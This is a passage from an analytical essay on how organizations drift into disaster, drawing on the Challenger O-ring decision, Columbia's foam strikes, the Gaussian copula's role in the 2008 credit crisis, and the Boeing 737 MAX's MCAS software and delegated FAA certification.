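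The launch constraint illustrates what Wynne described. Under Marshall's written definition, an open problem of this severity constrained the launch until somebody resolved it or showed that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy took a constraint to mean that he had to present the latest data at the readiness review and show that they were within past experience. Brian Russell of Thiokol thought everyone had to agree that the problem was under control, and he did not know that this constraint existed. In December 1985 Russell requested closure of the O-ring problem in the tracking system while his own team was still trying to fix it. When Rogers asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

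### The night before the launch

On 27 January the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F, and the flight at that temperature, 51-C, had the worst soot leakage in a field joint. That evening Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA and argued for delaying the launch.

The engineers argued that cold would make the primary ring seal more slowly. The ring has to seal the joint before it opens, which happens within a fraction of a second of ignition. Cold hardens the rubber and thickens the grease, so the ring would take longer to move into place. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared this to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. The secondary ring would probably catch any gas that got past the primary ring during the first 0.17 second, but its chances then fell and were slight after 0.33 second. In bench tests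 that imitated the opening joint, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. This limit also came from past practice, since 53°F was the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was creating a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Someone else pointed out that 61-A had leaked soot at 75°F. Boisjoly said that 51-C had leaked much more, but he could not quantify the danger when asked.

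George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. According to Boisjoly's testimony to the Commission, he and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until it was clear that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back and recommended launching. Its managers reasoned that a ring could lose about three times as much rubber as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would work if the primary did not. Lund later said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that it was not: "We couldn't prove absolutely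 that that motor wouldn't work."

The managers had seen no pattern when they compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage, but better evidence was available. When the Commission added the flights without damage, it found that field joints had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. One of those twenty, STS-4, cannot be counted because its boosters sank and could not be inspected, which leaves seven damaged flights out of 23. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven is C(7,4)/C(23,4) = 35/8,855, or about 1 in 250.

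The pattern is much weaker for O-rings in general, because nozzle rings burned on many warm flights. Either kind of joint was damaged on 14 of the 23 flights, and the same calculation then gives 1,001/8,855, or about 11 per cent. An engineer who looked at all the damage together could reasonably have missed the effect of cold.

### Fine-tuning and the rule of three

Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights is the kind of reasoning that Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, called fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have partly inconsistent goals, and both try to learn from experience. Repeated success makes them more confident that the next attempt will succeed, so they begin to see a safety margin that has never been needed as waste and trim it. Each trim lowers the real chance of success. Starbuck and Milliken held that this continues until a serious failure occurs.

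At NASA, people mostly adjusted the standard of acceptance. Engineers had fitted larger O-rings and thicker shims before the first flight, and nobody made the rings thinner to save money. But they raised the acceptable depth of erosion from zero to 0.090 inch, and the programme continued after a later flight exceeded that limit. Mulloy told the Commission that the margin was wide, because a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal, and the worst loss in a field joint had been 0.053. Alton Keel, who was questioning him, pointed out that the flight reviews had relied on 0.095 against a predicted 0.090, a margin of about 5 per cent. The claim that fine-tuning always ends in a serious failure is harder to support from this case, because an organization that stopped fine-tuning in time would have had no accident to study.

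A short calculation shows how little 24 safe flights can prove. Suppose that every flight has the same chance p of disaster, independently of the others. The chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with such a record at the usual 95 per cent level, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 24 it gives 12.5 per cent, and the exact equation gives 11.7 per cent. NASA's record of 24 flights without a loss therefore could not rule out a risk of losing one shuttle in every eight or nine flights, though the actual risk may have been lower. Ruling out a risk above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 flights without a loss.

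The rule also assumes that all the trials are alike. That assumption fails when a component changes between trials, and it failed here because the weather changed. Only four flights had taken off with joints at 63°F or below, and by the exact equation four successes give an upper limit of 53 per cent on the risk. There had been no flights at 31°F, the Commission's figure for Challenger's joints, so the record set no limit on the risk at that temperature.

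Counting only disasters also leaves out most of the evidence from the flights. The boosters usually came back, so engineers could measure the damage and, unlike Alaska's mechanics, they compared one measurement with another. But a burnt ring that had held could be interpreted as a near miss or as proof of a safety margin, an ambiguity that psychologists have since studied in laboratory experiments. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the second interpretation to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn makes the player think the next is safer.

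### Foam strikes on Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle. Insulating foam from the external fuel tank struck Columbia's left wing during launch in January 2003, and the damaged shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. Foam had hit shuttles before, and NASA had decided to treat such strikes as a maintenance matter. Dekker, citing the accident board's 2003 report, describes that decision as a change in starting conditions that eventually linked to the accident.

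Reclassifying a flight-safety problem as a maintenance problem can matter because people then have to make a repair before the next launch, rather than explain why the problem will not destroy the vehicle. Something similar had happened with the O-rings. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, told the Commission that the booster project had not classed their erosion as an anomaly. As a result, nobody logged it in the system that would have brought it to his office after each flight.

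Changing a part's category does not always have a large effect, though. In December 1982 Marshall moved the booster joint to a stricter category, from a part with a backup to one whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. Programme rules required a backup, so NASA headquarters signed a waiver the following March, a week before the next flight. Glynn Lunney, who approved the waiver at the level below, still expected two working seals in most cases. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall kept the old category for years. The stricter label changed little because the people using it did not believe it. This suggests that the milder label for foam may have partly reflected what people at NASA already thought, as well as affecting what they did next. The foam label was also not an initial condition in the ordinary sense, since foam could become a maintenance matter only after shuttles had come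 home with damage.

### Normalization of deviance or a knowing gamble

Vaughan's normalization of deviance explains how competent people could accept such damage in good faith. After 41-B, engineers reported damage outside the design, studied it, attributed it to a cause, set a limit, and formally accepted the risk. From then on, they treated damage within that limit as normal for the joint, and it no longer needed a new explanation. The procedure worked as intended at each step, so normalization can happen without anyone breaking a rule. The procedure also produced a written justification that the next review could cite. The top-level review in February 1985, for example, justified the risk by citing the review for 41-C.

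*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions from Vaughan's work and other studies that sustain this process. Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof onto whoever asks for caution, past success gives false assurance, and independent oversight weakens. Another condition is what Vaughan calls "structural secrecy", in which division of labour and reporting lines keep information from people who need it, even if no one hides it. After 51-C, for instance, Marshall's project office received an 18-page analysis that named cold as a concern, but the top-level review received only one page on the matter, which did not mention temperature.

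Vaughan argued against what Barkett and colleagues call the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly weigh a safety violation against its benefits and go ahead. The Commission came close to that view in places. It found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time.'" It also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarizes the Commission's verdict as that the managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous, but the amoral calculator model fits only if they had known.

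Several documents from before the accident support the view that the launch was a gamble. The 1982 classification listed loss of the crew as the effect of a failed joint. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his vice president in writing of a possible "loss of human life", and that October a manager at Thiokol opened a report on the seal team's progress with the word "HELP!" Mulloy knew of the engineers' objections the night before the launch but did not pass them on to Aldrich when the two spoke shortly afterwards.

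The record also contains evidence that officials did not knowingly gamble. The most senior officials could not have gambled that the objections were wrong, because nobody had told them about those objections. Mulloy had imposed the launch constraint, and after 51-C he demanded a full history of the erosion, which suggests he was not trying to hide the problem. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every earlier case and recommended both faster repairs and continued flights. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions, within the range of past experience. Much of the testimony about sincere belief comes from people who had reason to defend themselves, so the documents deserve more weight. For the years from 1981 to 1985, they mostly show engineers and managers arguing openly about a risk they thought they could keep within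 limits.

Normalization therefore better explains how the burnt seals became acceptable. It explains less fully what happened on the night of 27 January, when Thiokol's engineers said that the cold put the launch outside everything they had accepted before. The managers who overruled them were not necessarily gambling with lives, but they knew that the engineers objected. Columbia gives some support to Vaughan's side, because the character of the people in the 1986 teleconference cannot explain why NASA later accepted a different kind of damage under different managers.

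## The Gaussian copula, one risk model used across finance

Shuttle engineers could measure the burnt O-rings after each flight, but in Dekker's main example from finance, investors stopped examining the loans that might fail and relied on ratings that analysts had calculated with a formula called the Gaussian copula. The formula estimates how likely borrowers are to default, or fail to repay, in the same period. Dekker claims that it triggered a worldwide financial crisis and a deep recession. The journalist Felix Salmon had made a similar case in a 2009 Wired article, *The formula that killed Wall Street*.

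### Pools of loans and tranches

A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, turns a pool of loans into securities with different levels of risk. A bank sets up a separate company, which buys loans or bonds with investors' money and passes the borrowers' payments to them in a fixed order. Investors in the senior layer, or tranche, are paid first, while those in the lowest tranche are paid last and bear the first losses, so they earn more interest. Losses reach a tranche only after wiping out the one below it.

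Suppose every loan in a large pool has a 5 per cent chance of default. On average, 5 per cent of the loans will default, whether or not the defaults are connected. If borrowers default for unrelated reasons, losses will almost always be close to 5 per cent, and senior investors will lose nothing. If one recession can make most borrowers default at once, the pool will usually lose very little but occasionally lose almost everything. The value of a senior tranche therefore depends heavily on the correlation between defaults.

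*The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the first model of this kind to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who developed it between 1987 and 1991. David Li, who had trained as an actuary, later generalized the approach. He drew on research into annuities for married couples, where one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying. Li treated default as a kind of death and modeled how long each borrower would go before defaulting.

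### Li's formula

Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, gave the probability that two borrowers, A and B, both default within a year as

Pr[T_A < 1, T_B < 1] = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(F_A(1)), Φ⁻¹(F_B(1)), γ)

| Term | Meaning | Value for two loans with a 5% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| T_A, T_B | Years until A or B defaults | Unknown |
| F_A(1), F_B(1) | Chance that A or B defaults within one year | 0.05 each |
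| Φ⁻¹ | Turns a chance into a point on the bell curve (the normal, or Gaussian, distribution) | −1.645, because 5% of the curve lies below it |
| γ | Correlation between two bell-curve variables, one for each borrower | An estimate |
| Φ₂ | Chance that both variables fall below their points | The answer |

If γ is 0, the loans are independent and the probability that both default is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If γ is 1, the two variables are always equal, so both loans default whenever one does, which happens in 5 per cent of cases. Values in between require numerical integration, and for γ = 0.3 the probability is 0.71 per cent.

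The effect is much larger for a senior tranche. For a very large pool of identical loans, Vasicek found that the chance of more than a share x defaulting is

1 − Φ[(√(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p)) / √γ]

where p is each loan's chance of default. The last column below applies this to a tranche that starts to lose money once 30 per cent of the loans have defaulted.

| Correlation γ | Both of two loans default | Over 30% of a large pool defaults |
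|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | almost never |
| 0.1 | 0.37% | 0.014% |
| 0.3 | 0.71% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

The expected number of defaults is the same in every row, but an analyst who estimates γ as 0.1 when it is actually 0.3 will understate the risk to the senior tranche by a factor of almost 100.

Nobody can observe γ directly, so in the late 1990s practitioners commonly estimated it from how companies' share prices moved together. One textbook said this method had no theoretical justification. Li wrote that the problem of deriving joint behaviour from individual default risks has "no unique solution". Many joint distributions fit the same individual risks, and the bell curve was a convenient choice among them.

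### How adoption reinforced itself

Dekker describes the copula's spread as positive feedback, in which everybody started using it because everybody else did. He says little about how this worked inside a bank. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) provide that detail in *A device for being able to book P&L*, which draws on 114 interviews, 29 of them with "quants", the specialists who build financial models.

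Bonuses were the main reason the Gaussian copula stayed in use. A trader who sold a ten-year deal wanted the bank to count all the expected profit in the first year, since few traders stayed for ten. Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, had counted future profits this way indiscriminately, and regulators and auditors afterwards demanded credible estimates. Accountants more readily accepted estimates from the model that the rest of the market used. Risk controllers also used that model to judge whether a trader had offset the risks of a deal. A reform meant to stop banks from overstating profits helped to entrench a doubtful model, which is good evidence for Dekker's point that the protective structure can contribute to drift.

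Each new user of the Gaussian copula made it harder for the others to choose a different model. Traders at different banks negotiated complex deals by quoting correlations, so they needed similar models to understand each other. Every month a data service called Totem collected banks' prices for a set of imaginary CDOs and let each bank compare its own prices with the others'. One quant explained that a trader with a much better model could still lose money for years, because other traders would keep pricing with the old one. J.P. Morgan's quants devised the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it for its own valuations only about a year later, when everyone else was using it.

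Regulators relied on the model mostly indirectly, through credit ratings. The rating agencies, chiefly Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, used models from the copula family to rate CDOs. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, cites a count of more than 100 US federal laws and 50 regulations that incorporated ratings. Banks could also hold less capital against highly rated securities.

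### From inspecting loans to checking ratings

Dekker writes that users of the copula no longer needed to look at the quality of the underlying securities. MacKenzie's history of mortgage-backed securities (claims on the payments from a pool of mortgages) supports this claim for one important group of investors.

Most buyers of the senior tranches of these securities never examined the mortgages, but buyers of the riskier middle tranches, usually rated around BBB, often did. They could demand the electronic records of individual loans, spend up to a week on them, and refuse to buy unless the seller changed the pool of loans. Sellers had to listen, because the middle tranches were hard to sell and many deals could not go ahead unless those tranches sold.

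From about 2001, banks increasingly put these middle tranches into new CDOs, known as ABS CDOs. The people who assembled them only needed to know whether the new structure would earn the right ratings, which they could check by downloading Standard & Poor's rating software. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model the firm had used, he got a blank stare, because the firm had no model of its own. These CDOs bought so many middle tranches that they displaced the investors who had read the loan records. MacKenzie thinks this very likely cleared the way for more reckless mortgage lending.

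Because many firms used the same model, they also shared its errors. Suppose ten banks each have their own model, and each model has a one in ten chance of badly understating a risk. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten banks are wrong is one in ten billion, but if the banks share a model, it is one in ten. The average number of banks in error is one either way, so a supervisor who examined banks one at a time would see no difference. Sharing a model makes the banks' errors perfectly correlated, like defaults on loans with a correlation of 1. The same applies when many hospitals buy one vendor's model.

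Standard & Poor's rating software shows how such an error could spread. From November 2001, it assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same kind of loan, the same figure it already used for companies in the same industry. There was little data to support any figure for mortgage securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, argued that CDOs were so uniform in structure that any mistake in a rating model was compounded across many of them. More than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 affected securities that had carried the top rating, AAA.

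### Why Dekker calls the outcome emergent

According to Dekker, the outcome depended on the conditions in which people used the copula, not on the function itself. Checking every line of the mathematics in Li's paper would not have revealed that outcome. Lenders earned fees on loans they would soon sell, CDO managers earned more by handling more debt, and investors wanted higher interest at a given rating. Each used the formula for a local purpose, and none planned or could see the combined result. The same feedback then ran in reverse. When house prices stopped rising, some people became less willing to lend, which made others less willing too.

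Using a model can change the world in ways that make the model less accurate, an effect MacKenzie and Spears call counterperformativity. This effect strengthens the case for emergence. A modest correlation estimate let banks turn BBB mortgage securities into CDOs with very large AAA tranches. Strong demand for those CDOs displaced the buyers who had inspected loans and encouraged weaker lending, and large numbers of mortgages then failed together. An estimate based on earlier defaults could have been reasonable when an analyst made it and become wrong because so many people acted on it.

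### What practitioners knew

Dekker also writes that people used the copula to convince themselves that they had no risk at all. The interviews contradict this as a general description. MacKenzie and Spears spoke to eight quants before the crisis, when hindsight could not have shaped their answers. Five gave an opinion of the model. Four of them were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth came closest to defending it but conceded that it tended to underestimate extreme events.

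Under the model, a pool of loans has one correlation, which should explain the price of every tranche. In practice, the quants always had to enter a higher correlation for the safest tranche than for the middle ones. They took this as proof that the model was flawed, and several said it did not deserve to be called a model. One quant told the researchers in January 2007 that its most important role was as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

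A warning came in May 2005, when Standard & Poor's cut the debt of General Motors and Ford to junk status. Several hedge funds and some banks lost heavily, and on some days no correlation value could make the standard model match market prices. The disruption passed, and most banks kept using the model. After the much larger failures of 2007 and 2008, they modified it but still used it.

This evidence is compatible with local rationality, since a quant who disliked the copula still had good reasons to use it on any given day, even without believing in it. But the evidence fits poorly with an account of drift in which nobody notices the danger. In this respect the quants were more like Thiokol's engineers, who had doubts about the booster joint, than like the Alaska Airlines staff who approved longer greasing intervals.

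Deliberate exploitation is harder to reconcile with drift. Two interviewees described using optimization programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce large AAA tranches. High yields usually mean the market considers a security risky, so these programs tend to select securities whose ratings understate their risk. MacKenzie and Spears conclude that resourceful people consciously exploited the role of models in ratings. But they reject a purely selfish explanation, because even a selfish trader needs shared methods to work out what is profitable.

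### Whether the copula triggered the recession

The most sophisticated users of the copula did not suffer the worst losses. The derivatives departments of investment banks, where quants worked with Li's approach every day, lost sums of around a billion dollars, which a global bank can survive. The losses that crippled institutions came largely from ABS CDOs. MacKenzie and Spears cite losses of $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated total losses in the crisis at about $1.4 trillion. ABS CDOs accounted for $290 billion of this, the largest single category but only about a fifth of the total.

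Li's version of the copula was not central to the rating of these CDOs. The agencies mostly used simpler, single-period models, and Standard & Poor's switched to Li's type of model only in December 2005. This is a stronger defense of Li than of the copula, because his paper shows that CreditMetrics, an earlier single-period model, gives the same one-year result as his formula if the correlation is the same.

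The agencies' estimates of default rates were bad, as well as their estimates of correlation. They based their default rates for risky mortgages on records that began in the 1990s, when house prices rose almost continuously. In the example above, raising each loan's chance of default from 5 to 20 per cent while keeping γ at 0.3 lifts the risk to the senior tranche from 1.4 to about 23 per cent. Raising γ to 1 while keeping the chance of default at 5 per cent lifts that risk to only 5 per cent. A better copula using the same default rates could still have produced AAA ratings for bad loans.

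The evidence does not support Dekker's claim that the copula triggered the recession. By his own account, the collapse began when house prices stopped rising, and MacKenzie lists other causes, including years of low interest rates and large flows of savings from countries such as China. The evidence supports the narrower claim that copula models used in ratings helped banks build ABS CDOs on a huge scale, which weakened the checks on mortgage lending and concentrated the losses in major banks.

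An administrative decision at the rating agencies is a better example of sensitive dependence than Li's equation. ABS CDOs were a small business when they first appeared, and each agency already had one group for mortgage-backed securities and another for CDOs. The agencies let the mortgage group rate the underlying securities and the CDO group rate the CDO built from them, using only slightly modified methods. Neither group had to assess the whole chain from the borrower to the AAA tranche, and banks made money from the gap between the two methods.

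## The Boeing 737 MAX, an early design choice and delegated certification

The rating agencies' decision to keep two groups of analysts had large effects years later, which is roughly what Dekker means by sensitive dependence. The term comes from the mathematics of chaos, where it has a stricter meaning, and path dependence describes most of his examples better. Which idea applies affects how much anyone could have foreseen, and that matters for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

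### Sensitive dependence and path dependence

In mathematics, a system shows sensitive dependence if two almost identical starting points move apart exponentially. If the gap between them is δ₀ at the start, then after time t it is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is a positive number that measures how fast the gap grows. Growth stops when the gap is as wide as the system allows. A standard example is the rule x → 4x(1 − x), applied over and over to a number between 0 and 1. The gap doubles at each step on average, so two starting values that differ by a millionth lead to unrelated results after about 20 steps. Measuring the starting value ten times more accurately adds only about three steps of useful prediction.

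Path dependence means that an early choice becomes hard to reverse because later choices build on it. An urn with one red ball and one black ball is a simple model of how early events come to dominate. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the expected final share of red rises from 50 per cent to 67. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises the expected share only to 50.5 per cent. The share of red eventually settles, and the early draws affect it most. A chaotic system never settles, so a tiny nudge at the hundredth step has as much effect as one at the first.

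To demonstrate sensitive dependence in an organization, Dekker would need two nearly identical organizations that diverged, or one whose history could be rerun, and he has neither. Dekker and colleagues call the relabelling of shuttle foam strikes as maintenance issues an "infinitesimal change in starting conditions". But they also explain that maintenance issues went through a simpler bureaucratic process, which got shuttles ready faster. Each quick clearance gave NASA a reason to keep the label, which is path dependence. The 1960s approval of the DC-9's jackscrew, which later models such as the MD-80 inherited, is another example. The burnt-out taxiway light at Taipei shows neither sensitive dependence nor path dependence, since it was a last small fault in an airport that was already vulnerable. Dekker also allows that an organization may suppress a small difference instead of amplifying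 it, so his claim is weaker than the mathematical one.

Dekker and his co-authors argue that it is unfair to single out an everyday decision for punishment after an accident, because its link to the outcome was probably impossible to foresee. Exponential divergence would support that conclusion, but path dependence supports it less well, because people often know that they are committing themselves and can estimate how hard it would be to back out.

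### An old airframe and a promise about training

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the aircraft's 12th derivative. When Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its competing jet with more efficient engines, Boeing could either design a new aircraft or modify the 737 again. As Barkett and colleagues explain, modification was faster and cheaper. It also let Boeing certify the MAX as a variant, so airlines could avoid costly simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737.

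Nobody at Boeing could have thought this decision minor, unlike the changes Dekker describes as "no big deal" to the people who make them. Its consequences came through commitments Boeing made later. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decides how much training pilots need for a new variant, and Boeing wanted a level that pilots could complete on a computer. Sam Chui (2024), an aviation blogger who quotes the criminal charge against Boeing, reports that this would make the aircraft more attractive to airlines. Boeing also promised Southwest Airlines about $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. From then on, managers could put a price on any design change that might lead to simulator training, but they had no comparable figure for how much avoiding the training would reduce safety.

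The 737 sits low, with little room under its wings, so engineers mounted the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher than the old ones. When the nose pointed steeply upward, the engine housings produced extra lift, and the controls became lighter than certification rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the tailplane to push the nose down.

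### How MCAS gained authority over the tail

| | First design | As certified in 2017 | After the 2020 redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which it worked | High | High and low | High and low |
| What triggered it | A steep angle to the airflow and a high g-force | A steep angle, measured by one sensor | A steep angle, with two sensors in agreement |
| Tailplane movement per activation | Up to 0.6 degrees | Up to 2.5 degrees | No more than pilots can counter by pulling back |

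In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed, close to a stall, so engineers extended MCAS to cover those conditions. Because air flows more slowly over the tailplane at low speed, the software had to tilt the tailplane further to have the same effect. A slow approach to a stall does not produce a high g-force, so the engineers also stopped requiring one for MCAS to activate. Each change had a good engineering reason, but together they left a much stronger system that depended on a single sensor for the aircraft's angle of attack (its angle to the airflow).

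The added authority also made a slow pilot reaction more dangerous. MCAS moved the tailplane at about 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have reached the original limit in just over two seconds, before most pilots could respond. With the new limit, the tailplane moved about 1.1 degrees if the pilots reacted after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees if they took ten. If they corrected the trim with the switches on the control column, MCAS could activate again five seconds later.

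Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, so it classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Under the guidance, a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in a billion and must not result from a single fault. The lower classification therefore helped make reliance on one sensor acceptable.

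Boeing had evidence against the assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. In a 2006 safety report, the NTSB had already expressed concern about the more general problem of safety assessments that left out failures in the interaction between people and systems.

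The growth of MCAS only partly fits decrementalism. Alaska Airlines lengthened its greasing interval in several steps over 11 years, whereas most of the growth in MCAS came from one redesign that roughly quadrupled its authority. The engineers did, however, judge the new version partly by the old one, since they kept the assessment of pilots' reactions they had made for the weaker version.

### The two crashes

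Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement angle-of-attack sensor read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft had behaved the same way the evening before, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew cut power to the tailplane's motor. That crew landed safely but gave the mechanics an incomplete account.

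The Lion Air pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, because Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 to let it leave the system out. A warning that the two angle sensors disagreed also failed to work on most MAX aircraft, because it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017, planned to fix it in a later software update, and did not tell the FAA until after the crash.

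On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to the Ethiopian interim report, one angle-of-attack sensor showed 74.5 degrees while the other showed about 15. Boeing had by then told airlines about MCAS, so missing information explains less of this crash than of the first. The pilots cut power to the tailplane's motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tailplane back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

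In December 2018, FAA analysts calculated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. Officials let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. They may have believed that the risk was tolerable for a few months, but they accepted it knowingly rather than drifting into it.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA lets authorized companies do certification work on its behalf through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. Boeing employs and pays the members of its ODA unit, but they legally represent the FAA when they check whether a design meets the rules. Under an earlier system, the FAA appointed these representatives individually and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. Under ODA, which Boeing has used since 2009, the company selects them and they report to Boeing managers.

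The practical case for delegation is strong. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, an aviation blog post, puts the number of certification engineers at the FAA at roughly 400 and the number of engineers at Boeing at roughly 40,000 to 45,000, about 100 times as many. The people who understand a new system best usually helped to build it. Delegation also costs the government much less, as Understanding Society's *Sources of technology failure* points out, although manufacturers can then distort the oversight.

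The same arrangement can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. This does not require bribery. A regulator that delegates a task gradually loses the staff who could do it, and then has to rely on the company to explain which parts of a design deserve attention. If the aircraft fly safely, managers on both sides take the record as a reason to delegate more. Barkett and colleagues write that the trust built up over decades between Boeing and the FAA had become a substitute for independent checks. (They see the same weakness in AI developers that write and enforce their own safety rules.)

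Members of the ODA unit also had reason to fear for their careers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Some of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA.

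Information also failed to spread within the FAA, an example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 redesign of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training did not. The training staff thought MCAS would operate only in steep, high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never make.

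The FAA's managers sometimes overruled specialists who understood a problem. Several of the agency's experts thought that fragments from a burst engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables, and they wanted Boeing to protect the cables better. Boeing argued that it was too late for a redesign, and the managers sided with the company. The managers also overruled specialists who objected to reduced lightning protection on the Boeing 787. The House committee used such cases to support its charge of regulatory capture. They are good evidence that the FAA deferred to Boeing, but weak evidence about what caused the crashes, because neither dispute concerned MCAS.

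Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months proved the regulations themselves were flawed. Dekker had made a similar point about the approved maintenance intervals at Alaska Airlines.

### Delegation since the crashes

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. It required simulator training and redesigned software that can activate only once each time the nose rises too steeply. The remedy was conventional engineering aimed at the part that had failed, the kind of repair Dekker considers insufficient. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA, gives the agency a say over who serves in an ODA unit, and bars companies from interfering with the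 unit's members.

The FAA had separately taken back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. It did this for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. According to View from the Wing, officials tried to return the power to Boeing in August 2023, but the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the attempt stalled.

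From late September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue all the certificates for both models, because over eight months inspectors had seen "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's. This comparison is much better evidence than the agency had in 2023. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA would check aircraft the following week, so it shows only how they work under close observation.

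The restored power also differs from the one that mattered for MCAS, because both crashed aircraft matched the approved design and the fault was in that design. Boeing's ODA unit kept other delegated work throughout, and the FAA renewed its authorization for three years in May 2025.

### Drift or concealment

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. In an accompanying agreement that deferred prosecution for three years, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about the speeds at which MCAS could operate, and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion. DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021) lists $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, about a tenth of the total.

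Messages from November 2016 suggest how the deception began. Mark Forkner, then the MAX's chief technical pilot, had just seen MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator. He told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". If this was sincere, the redesign had gone ahead without the knowledge of the person whose job was to explain the aircraft to the FAA's training specialists, a failure that the theory of drift describes well. The charge covers the period that followed, as prosecutors alleged that from about that month until December 2018 the two pilots knowingly withheld information about the change.

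In the agreement, the Department of Justice (2021) acknowledged that other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the wider role of MCAS. The department judged that the misconduct was not pervasive, and PubKGroup reports that the department therefore did not require an independent monitor. Forkner was the only person to stand trial, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022.

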